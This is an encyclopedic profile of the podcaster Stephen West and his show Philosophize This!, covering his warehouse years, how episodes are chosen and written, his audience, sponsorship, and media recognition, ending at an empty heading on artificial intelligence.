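# Stephen West and the Philosophize This! podcast

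## From warehouse work to a first episode in 2013

Stephen West is an American podcaster who writes and presents *Philosophize This!*, a show that explains the work of philosophers to people who have not studied them. He has no university degree, and he began the show in June 2013 while working in a grocery warehouse in Seattle. By mid-2026 it had nearly 250 episodes, most of which West presents alone from a script. West (2013) promises in the show's listing that people can follow it without being "a graduate-level philosopher" if they listen to the episodes in order.

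Nearly everything on record about how the show began comes from West himself. The fullest account is *Stephen West*, a long conversation with the author and podcaster Tim Ferriss, recorded about twelve years after the launch. *A True Lover of Philosophy*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, quotes at length from a much earlier account, which West gave when the show had 20 episodes. The two accounts differ on some points, including what drew West to philosophy and how much he was still working at the warehouse once the show was running.

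### Two jobs, then one

Child Protective Services took West from his parents when he was nine. He grew up largely in group homes and foster care and ended up in Washington State. At 16 he was living on his own and paying rent, and he left high school because he had to work full time.

West started as a bagger at a Safeway supermarket and rose to helper clerk, stocking shelves and fetching things for customers. The job paid between seven and eight dollars an hour, which was too little to live on, so he took a second job at the Jo-Ann Fabrics next door. He told Ferriss that he stocked yarn from 4:30 in the morning until 12:30, then worked at Safeway from 3:30 until about nine. That is about thirteen and a half hours of work a day, which West later rounded up to two eight-hour jobs in Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release*, an interview by the philosophers Peter Singer and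 Kasia de Lazari Radek.

At about 17 and a half, West transferred to the Safeway warehouse, where a single job paid $14 an hour. It paid more because the work was harder. He lifted 50-pound boxes onto pallets on a concrete floor and was on call seven days a week. He remembers older colleagues walking to their cars as if their spines had been fused, and he told Ferriss that seeing them made him want to start a podcast.

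Warehouse work let West wear headphones for ten hours a day, a large advantage that he says he saw only later. An office or fast-food job would not have allowed this. He listened to philosophy audiobooks, podcasts and talk radio, including Howard Stern and *Loveline*, the call-in show with Adam Carolla and Drew Pinsky. He admired how these radio hosts could "paint pictures with their words". This was an unusual education for someone who would go on to explain philosophers such as Kant on a podcast.

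### How West came to philosophy

In *Interview with Stephen West of "Philosophize This!"*, West names Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and Sam Harris's *The Moral Landscape* as the first books that made him stop and think about what he was reading, though he doesn't consider them philosophy. Both belong to the New Atheism, a movement of the 2000s that attacked religious belief in books for a general public. West says he read them at 16 or 17. That is possible for *The God Delusion*, published in 2006, when he was at least 17, but not for *The Moral Landscape*, published in 2010, when he was past 20. He may be thinking of Harris's *Letter to a Christian Nation*, also from 2006, which The Tim Ferriss Show lists among the works for his episode. These writers gave him a sense that a person could question the framework through which he saw the world, and that a writer could make a wide public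 want to do so. He adds that philosophy later undid every assumption in those books.

West knew from therapists and counsellors that his childhood had left him with trauma, and he did not want to take it out on the people around him. He had no teacher or parent to ask, so he searched Google for the wisest person in the history of the world, hoping to gain some of that person's wisdom from books. The search led him to Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue in which Socrates cross-examines a famous teacher of rhetoric and his admirers about persuasion, power and justice. West read it, thought he understood it, and kept reading.

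West soon suspected that reading the original texts mostly meant projecting modern assumptions onto them, so he turned almost at once to secondary sources, in which scholars explain a philosopher's work. Even so, he describes the first couple of years as slow and discouraging. He later wrote the podcast for people in the position he had been in, who were interested in philosophy but didn't know how to start learning it.

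West's only formal study of philosophy was a class at a community college, and accounts of it conflict. He took it through Running Start, a Washington program that lets high-school students earn college credit, before work forced him to drop out. In the later interview he calls the class "really boring, really elitist" and says the teacher seemed to enjoy speaking a language that nobody else in the room understood. The course covered ethical theories with hardly any mention of the philosophers behind them or the times they lived in. It presented utilitarianism and consequentialism as rivals, although utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism, the view that the results of an act decide whether it is right. West says that he took the class before he read Plato and that it gave him no wish to read further.

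Daily Nous quotes West giving a very different account. He hated the teacher and the textbook but loved what he was learning, and said the class "changed me forever". That account is about a decade closer to the events, which counts in its favour. The web search makes a better story, and West has since told it in much the same words to several interviewers. Perhaps both are partly true, and he discovered philosophy in the class and Socrates through the search. Both accounts include his dislike of the teacher and the lesson he drew from it about how people put beginners off.

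How much he read by his early twenties is also uncertain. The Atlantic's 2024 profile, whose opening appears in RealClearBooks' *Warehouse Worker Who Became a Philosopher*, says he had read the entire Western canon by the age when most people finish college. West's early account is easier to believe. He said he read more than a hundred books about philosophy, until the shelf was full. Some were used textbooks that friends majoring in philosophy gave him in return for help with their assignments.

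### What made a podcast seem possible

West wanted to leave the warehouse for years before he did anything about it. He had assumed that only a genius could hold an audience, and he credits Ralph Waldo Emerson, the nineteenth-century American essayist, with changing his mind. In "Self-Reliance," Emerson argues for trusting one's own judgement over custom and received opinion. West applied this to YouTube. The people with successful channels seemed to him to have a message that matched something their viewers already felt, and the willingness to say it in public and take the consequences. They did not strike him as unparalleled thinkers. This is a loose reading of Emerson, who keeps the idea of genius but redefines it, near the start of the essay, as the belief that what is true for you in private is true for everyone.

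*The 4-Hour Workweek*, Ferriss's 2007 book about automating a business in order to work less, had a more practical influence on West. He told Ferriss that it made him question what it means to be rich and why people put off so much until retirement, and that it showed him the new ways to earn money online. He said he would not have thought a podcast possible without it. Although West had some reason to be generous to Ferriss on Ferriss's own show, he was specific about which assumptions the book made him question, and a warehouse worker who could listen for ten hours a day would likely have found a book about earning a living online useful.

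West played the strategy game *StarCraft II* at a high level, and through it he became friends with Jimmy Whisenhunt, a commentator on competitive video gaming. Whisenhunt took him aside and told him it would be a shame if he never tried something in media, even if he failed. West, who is competitive and by then hated his job, says the remark affected him strongly.

West's model for a solo podcast was Dan Carlin, whose *Hardcore History* tells stories from the past in episodes that can run for hours. Ferriss pointed out in the same conversation that Carlin is not a professional historian. West, similarly, is not a professional philosopher. He loved the feeling that Carlin was in the room talking to him. But he had heard an interview, with the comedian Dave Chappelle as he recalls, about a great jazz trumpeter who began by doing an impression of another player, and he resolved not to sound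 too much like Carlin.

### A gap beside the existing shows

West listened to philosophy podcasts on shift, and he names two of them. On *The Partially Examined Life*, a group of former philosophy graduate students discuss a text together. In *History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps*, Peter Adamson, then at King's College London, set out to cover the whole history of the subject, including the minor figures. West thought the people behind both shows were very smart and talented, but Daily Nous quotes his complaint that following such shows "requires a lot of previous knowledge", which the average curious person does not have. He wanted to make something more humanizing and closer to translation.

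A comparison of the opening episodes partly supports West's account. Adamson's *The Presocratics* had already begun with the Greek thinkers before Socrates and with Thales of Miletus, as *Episode #001* does (West, 2013), but the two hosts imagined different listeners. Adamson supplies a reading list that includes a nine-volume collection of early Greek philosophy and an edition in Greek and German, while West uses the zombie series *The Walking Dead* to explain why early settlements had time for philosophy. Not everyone felt the lack that West did. One admirer commenting under the Daily Nous post praised the *Partially Examined Life* hosts for making the toughest reading manageable and Adamson for making fine distinctions vivid, but valued West for making people think for themselves.

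Barry Lam, a philosopher who makes narrative podcasts, also says he wanted to hear a show that did not exist, in *Philosopher and Podcaster Barry Lam interviewed by Alex King*. But Lam came from inside the profession, while West presented himself as an outsider from the first episode. In it he leaves a disputed point about Heraclitus to "people a lot smarter than I am" who have given their lives to philosophy, and he jokes that an elderly professor at New York University will be upset if he does not address the quarrel over the word "Presocratic". He told Singer and de Lazari Radek that he had no "academic community" when he began reading. By 2020 his lack of credentials had become a selling point, and Conover (2020) billed him as a "self-taught philosophy expert" in *Philosophize Your Life with Stephen West*.

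### The $800 plan and the launch

West set out to earn $800 a month, enough to cover his half of the rent and utilities. At his starting wage of $14 an hour, that was about 57 hours' pay before tax, or a week and a half of full-time work. He borrowed this modest ambition from Scott, a man he played guitar with at the time, who waited tables at a seafood restaurant and wanted only enough weekend gigs and studio sessions to say that he played guitar for a living.

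The warehouse made the rest of the plan workable because it offered a weekends-only schedule. Weekend staff had guaranteed shifts instead of the usual seven days on call, and the company saved money by not having to give them benefits. Two eight-hour shifts a week at the same rate would have brought in roughly $970 a month and left West five days free to write and record.

It is less clear when he made the switch. Ferriss assumed that West had cut back to two days a week before the launch, and West did not correct him. But when 20 episodes were out, West still said that his day began at five every morning and his shift ended at four in the afternoon, and that he then had to read, write, record and edit while his body ached. What he told Ferriss is consistent with this, because he said he could go in only at weekends *if* he found the $800. He most likely launched the show while working full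 shifts, then cut them back once it could bring in its share of the money.

He spent a few months preparing for the launch by listening to podcasts about podcasting and reading books about it. He also read about blogging, because there was so little material on podcasting. Nobody outside the companies that ran the podcast directories knew how they chose which shows to promote, so he read every theory he could find. He concluded that he should focus on the first days, and on launch day he got everyone he knew to listen and leave an honest review.

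On the show's site, West dates the first episode to June 6, 2013, and says it was the first creative thing he had ever said into a microphone. His age at the time is less certain. The 2024 RealClearBooks profile opens with him working in the warehouse at 24, eleven years earlier, while West says in *Interview with Stephen West of “Philosophize This!”* that he was 25 when he started. Both can be right if he turned 25 in 2013, shortly before the launch; otherwise, one is off by a year.

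Within its first week, the show appeared in New and Noteworthy, a section of Apple's iTunes store that promoted recent podcasts. West's preparation or the lack of competition in 2013 may have earned it the place, but he does not claim to know how the selection worked. The company that hosted his audio files soon contacted him about advertising, which he did not want at that point.

West told Daily Nous's readers that the show was a way of serving other people, which he could not see how to do by stacking freight. He now calls his early ambitions naive. He thought philosophy was close to a cure-all that the world was missing, and that he was the man to provide it. He has also said that he started out wanting to do anything other than pick boxes for a living. In a note he later attached to the first episode, he suggests that anyone who finds it slow or embarrassing skip ahead to around episode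 90.

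## How the episodes are chosen and written

West advises listeners to skip ahead to episode 90, but in the show's listing he tells beginners to listen in order. The original plan was to start with the earliest Greek philosophers and move forward in time, so that listeners met each thinker after the people that thinker was answering. West told Joel Tannenbaum in *Interview with Stephen West of “Philosophize This!”* that he never had an end point in mind.

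### From Thales to Hegel

West begins the first episode with early humans leaving Africa and follows them through the Fertile Crescent to the settled towns of the Greek coast, where people had time for philosophy. He then defines metaphysics as the study of what the world consists of and how it got here, and explains Thales's reasons for thinking that everything is water: living things need it, it takes the shape of any container, and it can be ice, liquid or steam. The episode's web page, *Ionian Pre-Socratic Philosophy*, lists three books by academic specialists for further reading.

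West told Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, that his early scripts were about 4,000 words long and took about 30 minutes to read aloud. The lengths in West's episode list vary considerably. An introduction to Hegel lasts under 19 minutes, and an episode on superstition lasts 49. The early episodes rely heavily on jokes and on stories from the philosophers' lives. West says Thales would have been the perfect star of the dating show *The Bachelor*. According to its notes, the episode on Boethius, a Roman philosopher who wrote while awaiting execution, includes a comparison with Eeyore selling a rice cooker on a shopping channel.

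West moved quickly through the history of philosophy in chronological order, reaching Augustine in February 2014, Hobbes that June, Descartes by August and Hegel in September 2015. He spent at least eight episodes on Kant. But he was already interrupting the chronology for topics such as optimism, insecurity and how to win an argument, and in August 2016 he covered Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* nine days before he began on Nietzsche, who died before she was born. By the end of 2018 he had reached Gilles Deleuze, a French philosopher who died in 1995, so little of the chronology remained.

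### The arcs

What replaced the timeline was the arc, a run of episodes on one theme or thinker. West told Tannenbaum that there had been several pivots, including a political arc and a later turn to living thinkers and to questions about consciousness, free will and AI. The main arcs since 2019 are these:

| Subject | Episodes | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Political philosophy, including Carl Schmitt, Hannah Arendt, Robert Nozick and Friedrich Hayek | #130 to #140 | April 2019 to March 2020 |
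| Byung-Chul Han on burnout and the pressure to achieve | #188 | September 2023 |
| Slavoj Žižek on ideology | #196 to #201 | February to May 2024 |
| Mark Fisher on capitalism and the loss of a future | #203 | June 2024 |
| Religion, mysticism and phenomenology | from #214 | from October 2024 |
| Fyodor Dostoevsky | between #216 and #224 | winter of 2024–25 |
| Albert Camus | #224 to #228 | March to May 2025 |
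| William Shakespeare | #241 to #243 | November to December 2025 |
| Alasdair MacIntyre | #244 to #247 | February to May 2026 |

West often returns to earlier thinkers and lets one topic lead into another. In 2025 he came back twice to Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who writes in German, and that August he returned to Dostoevsky with *The Gambler*. He approached religion through phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, asking whether belief in God has to mean belief in a man in the sky or can be something closer to a daily practice.

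Since then he has also spent much more time on literature. In 2025 alone, he covered novels by Camus, Franz Kafka, Milan Kundera and Mary Shelley, as well as three Shakespeare plays. He told Ferriss that he would like to write philosophical fiction one day, so the change probably reflects his own taste as well as his listeners'. The listing for the fourth MacIntyre episode, *The Failure of the Modern University* (May 2026), still described the show as covering thinkers in chronological order, though new episodes had not done so for years.

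### How listeners choose the next subject

West says the sequence looks planned only in hindsight. After an episode comes out, listeners write to say they loved it and that it reminded them of something else they had read. If he gets 20 emails about the same thing, he makes that the next episode. Because listeners suggest subjects close to the one they have just heard, each episode seems to lead naturally to the next. He compares this to the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil's idea of a person as a conduit through which the universe acts.

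Listeners contributed to episodes from early on. West used arguments from his Twitter followers in the 2014 episode on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet, and he answered listeners' questions in the second part of *How To Win An Argument*. Listeners' emails don't fully explain the order of episodes, because West also plans some of them as series. He called the first Žižek episode a primer for the rest of a series, and at the end of the second MacIntyre episode he announced what the third would cover. Listeners seem to mostly choose where a series starts, and West plans it from there.

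In their conversation, Ferriss warned that a podcaster who relies too much on audience reaction can turn into a caricature of whatever did best. He guards against this by choosing four or five things he would be happy to do anyway, then seeing which of them people like. West said he would keep listening to his listeners. Twenty emails is also a small sample, and it comes from people who liked the last episode enough to write. Still, West has spent an episode on Keiji Nishitani, a Japanese philosopher of nihilism and Zen, which suggests he isn't chasing the largest possible audience.

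### Taking a thinker apart

West thinks of a philosopher as a collection of assumptions and a set of questions that seemed worth answering at the time. A philosopher's assumptions about metaphysics shape their assumptions about knowledge, which shape their ethics, which shapes their politics. To write an episode, West starts with one assumption, gives the philosopher's justification for it and follows its consequences, so that the result "feels like a story".

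As early as 2015, West began an interview about David Hume by asking what problems faced Hume's generation and which of them Hume thought he was solving. His guest in that interview, *Episode #055*, was the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci of the City University of New York.

For example, *Episode 245* (April 2026) covers *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry* by MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher who died in 2025. West opens with MacIntyre's basic assumption that there is no "view from nowhere" in ethics, meaning that anyone who makes a moral claim already has some idea of what a human life is for and what counts as a good reason. West then looks for the assumptions in three approaches to morality.

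MacIntyre named the encyclopedic approach after the ninth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, from the late nineteenth century. Its followers treat a moral problem roughly as a scientist treats a factual one. They define the terms, gather the evidence and expect reasonable people to agree. Though they believe they assume nothing, West says they take for granted that morality is about rules and duties, that virtue is the habit of following them, and that lasting disagreement must come from somebody's confusion. In politics, he adds, a society with no shared idea of what people are for may fall back on bureaucracy, procedure and lawsuits, and may have few arguments against a rival that simply seizes power.

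The genealogical approach comes from Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist asks where a moral idea came from, who gains from it and who suffers. In West's account, MacIntyre admires this as criticism but thinks it undermines itself. Someone who rejects the identities society offers and invents a new one must then trace the origins of that one too, and so on without end.

West presents a debate between an encyclopedist and a genealogist over whether a university should ban a speaker for hate speech online. The encyclopedist asks what hate speech is, whether a ban would reduce harm and which rights apply. The genealogist distrusts the word "harm" and asks how administrators could use it later. Their deeper disagreement, beneath the apparent one about the ban, is over what would settle the question.

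MacIntyre prefers a third approach, based on tradition, in which morality means forming people who have good judgement within a community and its practices. West raises the objection that this makes every tradition as good as any other. MacIntyre answers that a tradition has to do things such as guide people through a crisis, survive criticism and learn from rivals, and that some traditions do these things badly. By these standards, he thinks the best tradition is the one that combined the ideas of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

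The episode explains a difficult book clearly, though the book also suits West unusually well because MacIntyre, like him, thinks the real argument lies in the assumptions. The episode leaves out any liberal reply to the charge that liberalism produces weak leaders and endless lawsuits. West makes clear that comparing the first two approaches to modernism and postmodernism is his own shorthand, not MacIntyre's, but elsewhere he moves between reporting MacIntyre and guessing what MacIntyre would say. A listener who hasn't read the book can't always tell which is which.

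### Secondary sources and borrowed beliefs

West suggests that beginners find a subject that interests them and look it up in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* before reading the great books, which will then make more sense. He told Ferriss that somebody who starts with Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*, which is about 700 pages long, will get very little out of it because they won't know why Sartre cared about the questions. The encyclopedia is a free reference work by academics, which West considers a step up from Wikipedia but not infallible.

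That is sound advice for most people, but readers tend to keep the first interpretation they meet. West's show is often two steps from the original texts, because it is a secondary source written from other secondary sources.

When he reads for an episode, West tries to hold a philosopher's view for a while without adopting it. He described this to Ferriss as "method acting a thinker" for people who want to know about that thinker, and he thinks it took him years to learn. In 2015 he had described something less deliberate, telling Pigliucci that when he read one philosopher for long enough, he started to pick up pieces of that person's personality. He called reading philosophy a kind of self-emptying, "like a spiritual practice without God", on Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer.

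West's way of presenting philosophers seems to persuade his audience. In February 2024 a listener wrote on Chartable, a site that collected podcast reviews, that West presents the strongest form of nearly every thinker's view. The listener would finish one episode in full agreement, then agree just as much with the next, which explained why the last was wrong. In September 2025 West followed an episode on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with one called *The Stoics Are Wrong*. People who hear only one episode of such a pair will get a much less balanced picture.

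### Not taking sides

West treats his refusal to take political sides as part of the same habit. He told Tannenbaum that people often think they are doing politics when they are really doing philosophy. A person with a philosophy expects others to test it, but once the same beliefs become a political identity, anyone who questions them looks like an opponent and anyone who revises them looks like a flip-flopper. He cites a speech in which Camus, as West paraphrases it, said that politics should do the housekeeping and not settle our domestic disputes. West says that by not picking a side, he is continuing to do philosophy.

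MacIntyre would probably question West's neutrality, since he holds that nobody stands outside every tradition. West can fairly reply that he claims only to keep testing his views, not to have none. But choosing subjects is also a kind of judgement, and his neutrality is clearer within episodes than in the list of subjects. Between September 2023 and July 2024, he gave many episodes to critics of capitalism or liberal society, including Han, Žižek, Fisher and several anarchists. He also covered anarcho-capitalism, and had earlier covered Hayek and Nozick, so the record is broader than that one year suggests.

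### From cure-all to one path among several

West no longer sees philosophy as a cure-all. He told Tannenbaum that it is a good path for a certain kind of person, and that others may develop just as well through martial arts or literature. When Ferriss, whose family had serious medical problems, asked for practical philosophies that might help, West offered to list some but would not prescribe any. He thought that expecting a philosophy to cure anxiety was a trap, and that a daily practice such as Ferriss's meditation was more likely to help.

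In his twenties, West took rules for living from philosophers. He now sees each philosopher's work as a snapshot of a changing world, and philosophy as an activity, just as painting is an activity and not a particular work like the *Mona Lisa*. He still thinks philosophy matters a great deal. He pointed out to Ferriss that Isaac Newton called his subject natural philosophy, and that Adam Smith was a moral philosopher before anyone thought of him as an economist.

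West now doubts himself as much as he doubts philosophy. He told Singer and de Lazari-Radek that he had wasted a lot of time reading philosophy without acting on it. When an old woman ahead of him in a queue chats to the cashier, he knows it may be her only conversation all month, but he still gets frustrated. West asked Singer what he would do in his place. Singer replied that getting people to think about philosophy is part of changing the world, but that he would want to do more directly about factory farming and extreme poverty.

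### What scholars and listeners make of it

Academics have praised the show more than they have criticized it. The Daily Nous post commended West's "inspiring enthusiasm" when the show had only 20 episodes, and readers' comments over the following years are almost all admiring. The most informative is from Henry Kass, who had taught political philosophy for over 50 years and wrote in 2019 that West's introduction to Heidegger was the most lucid he had come across. Another commenter had detested Derrida, Hegel and Plato but came to appreciate them. These commenters are fans who chose to write, and apart from Kass, few of them say anything that helps show whether West gets the philosophers right.

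James, a student of philosophy, politics and economics at University College, Oxford, reviewed the show in 2022. He found it through Camus, and the episodes on existentialism encouraged him to read Camus's own work, as West hopes listeners will do. James liked the chronological order but found that episodes don't rely much on earlier ones, so listening in order may matter less than West suggests. He credits West with considering opposing arguments within an episode. West does this with the relativism objection to MacIntyre, but he leaves out the liberal side. Anna Closas, who reviewed the show for the website E-International Relations in 2020, begins by describing philosophy as the attempt to turn our world into a problem. West similarly defines it as the disruption of common sense.

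The Pigliucci interview is better evidence of West's accuracy, because a specialist responds to his ideas as he offers them. West suggested that Hume wanted to stop genius from being wasted, as when Newton spent years on alchemy and the Bible. Pigliucci didn't know of any textual evidence for this. He thought it a plausible reading of Hume's attitude to Descartes, but said that Newton was a role model for Hume, though Hume would probably have thought the alchemy a waste of time. West also asked whether Hume would have joined the New Atheists, and Pigliucci thought he was too sceptical and too friendly to do so. SelfAwarePatterns' *Stephen West and Massimo Pigliucci discuss David Hume* (2015), a blogger's response, picks out that answer as one of the interesting parts. West took the corrections well and left them in the episode.

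He also makes plain mistakes. He placed Hume in the seventeenth century, although Hume was born in 1711. In the first episode, he dates the earliest Presocratics to 620 BC and calls that 2,000 years ago, which is about six centuries short. He also places the Fertile Crescent where Europe meets Africa, although most of it is in western Asia. These mistakes don't affect the philosophy much, but students shouldn't rely on the early episodes for dates. West told Ferriss that those episodes are "brutal" to listen to now and compared them to an audition tape that everybody can see, though some listeners enjoy hearing him improve.

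A reviewer on Audible complains that West makes snide comments about Christianity instead of examining what it teaches. The early episodes partly support this. In the first, West says that Thales, living among people who credited everything to the gods, was like someone living in modern-day Alabama. He told Ferriss that he had dismissed religious arguments for years, until reading Kierkegaard changed his mind. The complaint is much weaker for episodes since October 2024, in which he takes mystics and religious thinkers seriously, although he still doesn't believe in a God who hands down moral rules from the sky.

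West usually acknowledges that he is simplifying before critics can point it out. He warned Ferriss that his account of Deleuze was "a big oversimplification", and in the notes to the first Žižek episode he promises only as much of an introduction as about 35 minutes allows. When Ferriss asked what message he would put on a billboard, West said that reducing wisdom to a single quotation was close to the opposite of what he does.

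## Audience, income and public recognition

The size of West's audience is hard to estimate. In June 2026, the podcast's page on Rephonic, a database that marketers use to find podcasts, showed an average of 4.9 stars from about 65,200 ratings across several apps. Ratings build up over years, and one person can rate a show on more than one app, so the total is not a count of current listeners. But most people who listen to a podcast never rate it, so the number who have heard this one is probably much larger than the number of ratings.

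Reliable figures for downloads, chart positions, Patreon members, and YouTube subscribers and views are hard to find. Rephonic sells its own figures to subscribers, but it calls its data on who listens "predictive", meaning they are estimates. In April 2025 Ferriss asked West to describe each part of the business, and West listed the parts but gave no figures. He did say that listeners particularly liked the Dostoevsky series.

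West told Ferriss he had released 225 episodes, and Rephonic counted 247 about 14 months later. When de Lazari-Radek and Singer interviewed West, she said he had released more than 500, but a note in the version published on Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer corrects this to about 250. According to West's listing on Deezer, a music and podcast app, he released 24 episodes in 2025, which matches the schedule of one every two weeks that he described to Ferriss. He released only four in the first five months of 2026.

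### Who listens

West told Joel Tannenbaum, in *Interview with Stephen West of “Philosophize This!”*, that his listeners vary so much in age and interests that he finds it hard to know what any one of them is like. The 50 Apple Podcasts reviews that Chartable collected between December 2023 and April 2024 came from 13 countries, including Egypt, India, Israel and the Czech Republic. One reviewer in Canada wrote partly in Arabic to show West that he had fans all over the world. Another, in New Zealand, listened to the show to get through long days of manual labour in a forest, much as West once listened to other people's podcasts while working in a warehouse. Commenters on Daily Nous include a 70-year-old and a father whose children go unusually quiet in the car when the show is on.

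Some listeners are students. Homerton College, Cambridge, recommends the show to applicants and suggests particular episodes, including episodes 28 and 29, on Descartes. According to the podcast's website, the audio file for episode 29 disappeared years ago and only a transcript remains.

YouTube appears to be a sideline. By July 2023, West's episode notes on Chartable linked to a channel of clips from the show. The links published with the Ferriss interview on tim.blog (2025) include a YouTube channel, which Ferriss called on air by the podcast's name, without the word "clips". It is unclear when either channel began, or whether the second carries the podcast's audio or video made for YouTube. West's notes for episodes from December 2024 to February 2026 link to Instagram, X and Facebook but not to YouTube. Ferriss thought the show was focused enough to survive as audio, with video optional.

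### Ten years without sponsors

West turned down advertising at the launch and relied on listeners, who could pay him a regular sum through Patreon. Professional marketers also volunteered to help, and West tried some of their ideas, but he told Ferriss that he would rather put the effort into the episodes. He thinks that if people don't want to live without something, word of it will spread.

It is unclear when the Patreon page opened. The notes for 2014 episodes on the show's website link to Patreon, one-off contributions and merchandise, but those notes have since been rewritten. The notes for an episode on Pascal, for example, recommend a biography published in 2025.

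Advertising came much later. West told Ferriss that he started it around the time his son was born, at "maybe episode 180", and he hoped listeners would be sympathetic after so long without any. His notes on Chartable suggest a slightly later start. They list no sponsors for episodes 183 and 184, released in July and early August 2023. The notes for episode 185, released on August 10, list the first sponsors there, BetterHelp, which sells online therapy, and LMNT, which sells electrolyte drinks. If there were none before that, the show went just over ten years without advertising.

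Occasional advertisements in the early years are harder to rule out. The website lists no sponsors for episodes 26 to 45, but that doesn't show there were none, because it also lists none for episode 192, *Should we overthrow the government tomorrow?*, and West listed three for that episode in the notes he sent to podcast apps. A listener who defended West in a March 2024 review remembered him working for years supported only by Patreon, which fits his account.

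No figure for West's income is available either. De Lazari-Radek described it as more than adequate to support him and his family, and he did not correct her in the published conversation. Such an income would be well above the $800 a month he had hoped for in 2013.

### Choosing sponsors

People who sell advertising told West that he did not have a "transactable market". He told Tannenbaum that companies usually want to reach a particular group, such as people aged 18 to 35 with a shared interest, but that interest in philosophy is spread too widely for that. This may well have lowered the price he can charge, but all 24 episodes in 2025 had at least one sponsor, and most had two or three. BetterHelp sponsored 15 episodes, NordVPN (which sells private internet connections) 13, and the medical booking service Zocdoc 11. The other seven companies sold things like clothes, razors and ready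 meals. These are products for almost anybody, as one would expect with such a mixed audience.

West reads his sponsors' advertisements himself during episodes. Tannenbaum told West that he did not believe Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer and now a podcaster, wore the underwear he advertised, but that West's recommendations felt more real. Sponsors pay for that impression of sincerity, so West has to be careful about what he recommends.

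West's main test is whether he uses the product and has benefited from it. He also looks into the company, though he accepts that he can only find out so much and that every company has done something bad if you dig deep enough. He told Tannenbaum that he had no fixed policy and had not settled the matter by soul-searching at the start. He decides case by case and remains conflicted.

Outsiders can't check whether West uses everything he advertises. BetterHelp is at least plausible, since he told Singer and de Lazari-Radek that he had been through several kinds of therapy. The razors are a little less plausible, because he advertised Henson's in April 2024, according to his notes on Apple Podcasts, and Harry's less than a year later. He may have switched brands, but ten sponsors in a year is a lot of products for one person to have benefited from.

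Some of the sponsorships also seem at odds with the episodes. In May 2024 West finished his series on Žižek with an episode that discussed resisting shallow consumption, and the episode notes offered $30 off at Aura Frames. The episodes on Mark Fisher's criticism of capitalism had sponsors too. West was explaining Žižek's and Fisher's ideas, not endorsing their politics, so the sponsorships don't make him a hypocrite. But a listener persuaded by the Žižek episode might reasonably find the discount offer jarring.

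West dislikes reading words that somebody else has told him to say and finds it arduous to hit the points a sponsor wants. He told Tannenbaum that he would never run another advertisement if he had millions of dollars in the bank and knew that his children could go to college and his wife would be secure if he died. He said he would stop "as soon as I possibly can", but those conditions could take years to meet, even if his family lives comfortably in the meantime. He was still thanking a sponsor, NordVPN, in spring 2026.

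### Accusations of selling out

In March 2024, seven months after the first sponsors appeared, a reviewer on Chartable wrote that the advertisements "really kill it" and that it was a shame West had to sell out. The reviewer could have put up with advertisements at the beginning of an episode but hated them throughout. A week later another listener replied that West had worked hard for years and should be allowed to make money, and pointed out that anyone could pay $1 a month to listen without advertisements.

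If that price is right, listeners can avoid the interruptions for $12 a year, so the objection is weak as a complaint about money. It is stronger as a complaint about the free show, which most people presumably hear. Only these two of the 50 reviews from those four months discuss advertising, but people who stopped listening because of it may not have written reviews, so the number of annoyed listeners may be higher than the reviews suggest.

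Listeners have also disagreed about West's political impartiality. In an Apple Podcasts review headed "Sold out", dated August 28, 2024, a listener who had discovered philosophy through the show complained that West's political views were now obvious and that he was no longer impartial. Others had reacted differently to the previous year's episodes on critics of capitalism. That February, just after four episodes on anarchism, a Chartable reviewer wrote that West had no discernible agenda except to educate people. About a year later, Tannenbaum said West's audience was politically diverse and praised his skill in avoiding taking sides.

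### The Atlantic and the interviews that followed

On Daily Nous, an admirer asked around 2019 why West wasn't more famous, and others later proposed him for a National Endowment for the Arts grant and a MacArthur "genius" award. The comedian Adam Conover interviewed him in 2020. By early 2024 West had appeared on a podcast by Liza Powell O'Brien, and one person who heard him there looked up his show and listened to it all day.

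The most prominent recognition came in August 2024, when The Atlantic published a profile by Thomas Chatterton Williams, "The Warehouse Worker Who Became a Philosopher". The newsletter NextDraft recommended it in *Thinking Outside the Boxes* on August 20, and RealClearBooks featured it on August 28. When West spoke to Ferriss, he described his work more modestly than the headline does, as "teaching philosophy".

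Williams's profile opens with West in the warehouse, telling himself to be grateful because the work was "better than 99.9 percent of jobs that have ever existed". West told Ferriss how much he had hated the job, though he added that, looking back in his thirties, he could see no good reason to have hated it. The two accounts are compatible, since West may have told himself to be grateful because he hated the job.

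The profile helped bring about the Ferriss interview. Dave Elitch, a drummer and friend of Ferriss's, sent it to him. Ferriss and his producer had both listened to the show long before, but the profile made Ferriss look at West again, and he began their conversation in April 2025 by reading its first lines aloud. Singer and de Lazari-Radek also began with foster care and the warehouse when they interviewed West for their own podcast, *Lives Well Lived*. Much of this attention is clearly for West's life story, which is unusual and easy to tell. Ferriss and Singer also asked him at length about philosophy. When Singer asked whether he thought some philosophers were closer to the truth than others, West described how reading them affects him and did not name any favourites.

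West has not tried to turn the attention into a larger public presence. When Ferriss asked why West kept such a small digital footprint, he joked that he lacked the talent for a bigger one, then said he receives offers but mostly tries to keep his life simple. He has his wife, his children and the show, and he credits the show's supporters with making that possible. He also stops working when he isn't absorbed, even if that makes him less productive, because he wants to still be writing and enjoying it in 20 years.

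### The book

West did accept an offer to write a book. Tannenbaum mentioned in early 2025 that he was writing it, and West told Ferriss that April that he had a deal. He expected the book to come out in 2026 and bring him into a different market. He gave neither of them a title or a publisher, and he doesn't seem to have announced either since. His episode notes from February 2026 list only a sponsor and the usual links, with no mention of a book. It is unclear whether the book came out that year as he expected. He released episodes more slowly in 2026 and may have been busy finishing it, though there could be many other reasons.

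Ferriss expected the book to do well because West already had an audience, and he advised West to think about what he would do with the freedom that success would give him. He warned that authors often feel pressure to write the same book again, and said a second book is a good time to try something different because they can always go back. West already had his philosophical fiction in mind, since he does not want to teach philosophy forever, but he sounded unsure that anyone would want to read it and twice asked Ferriss whether he really thought people would. West had recently started writing some for fun and found the process the same as writing an episode, except that "it's just not real."

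## How artificial intelligence became a subject of the show

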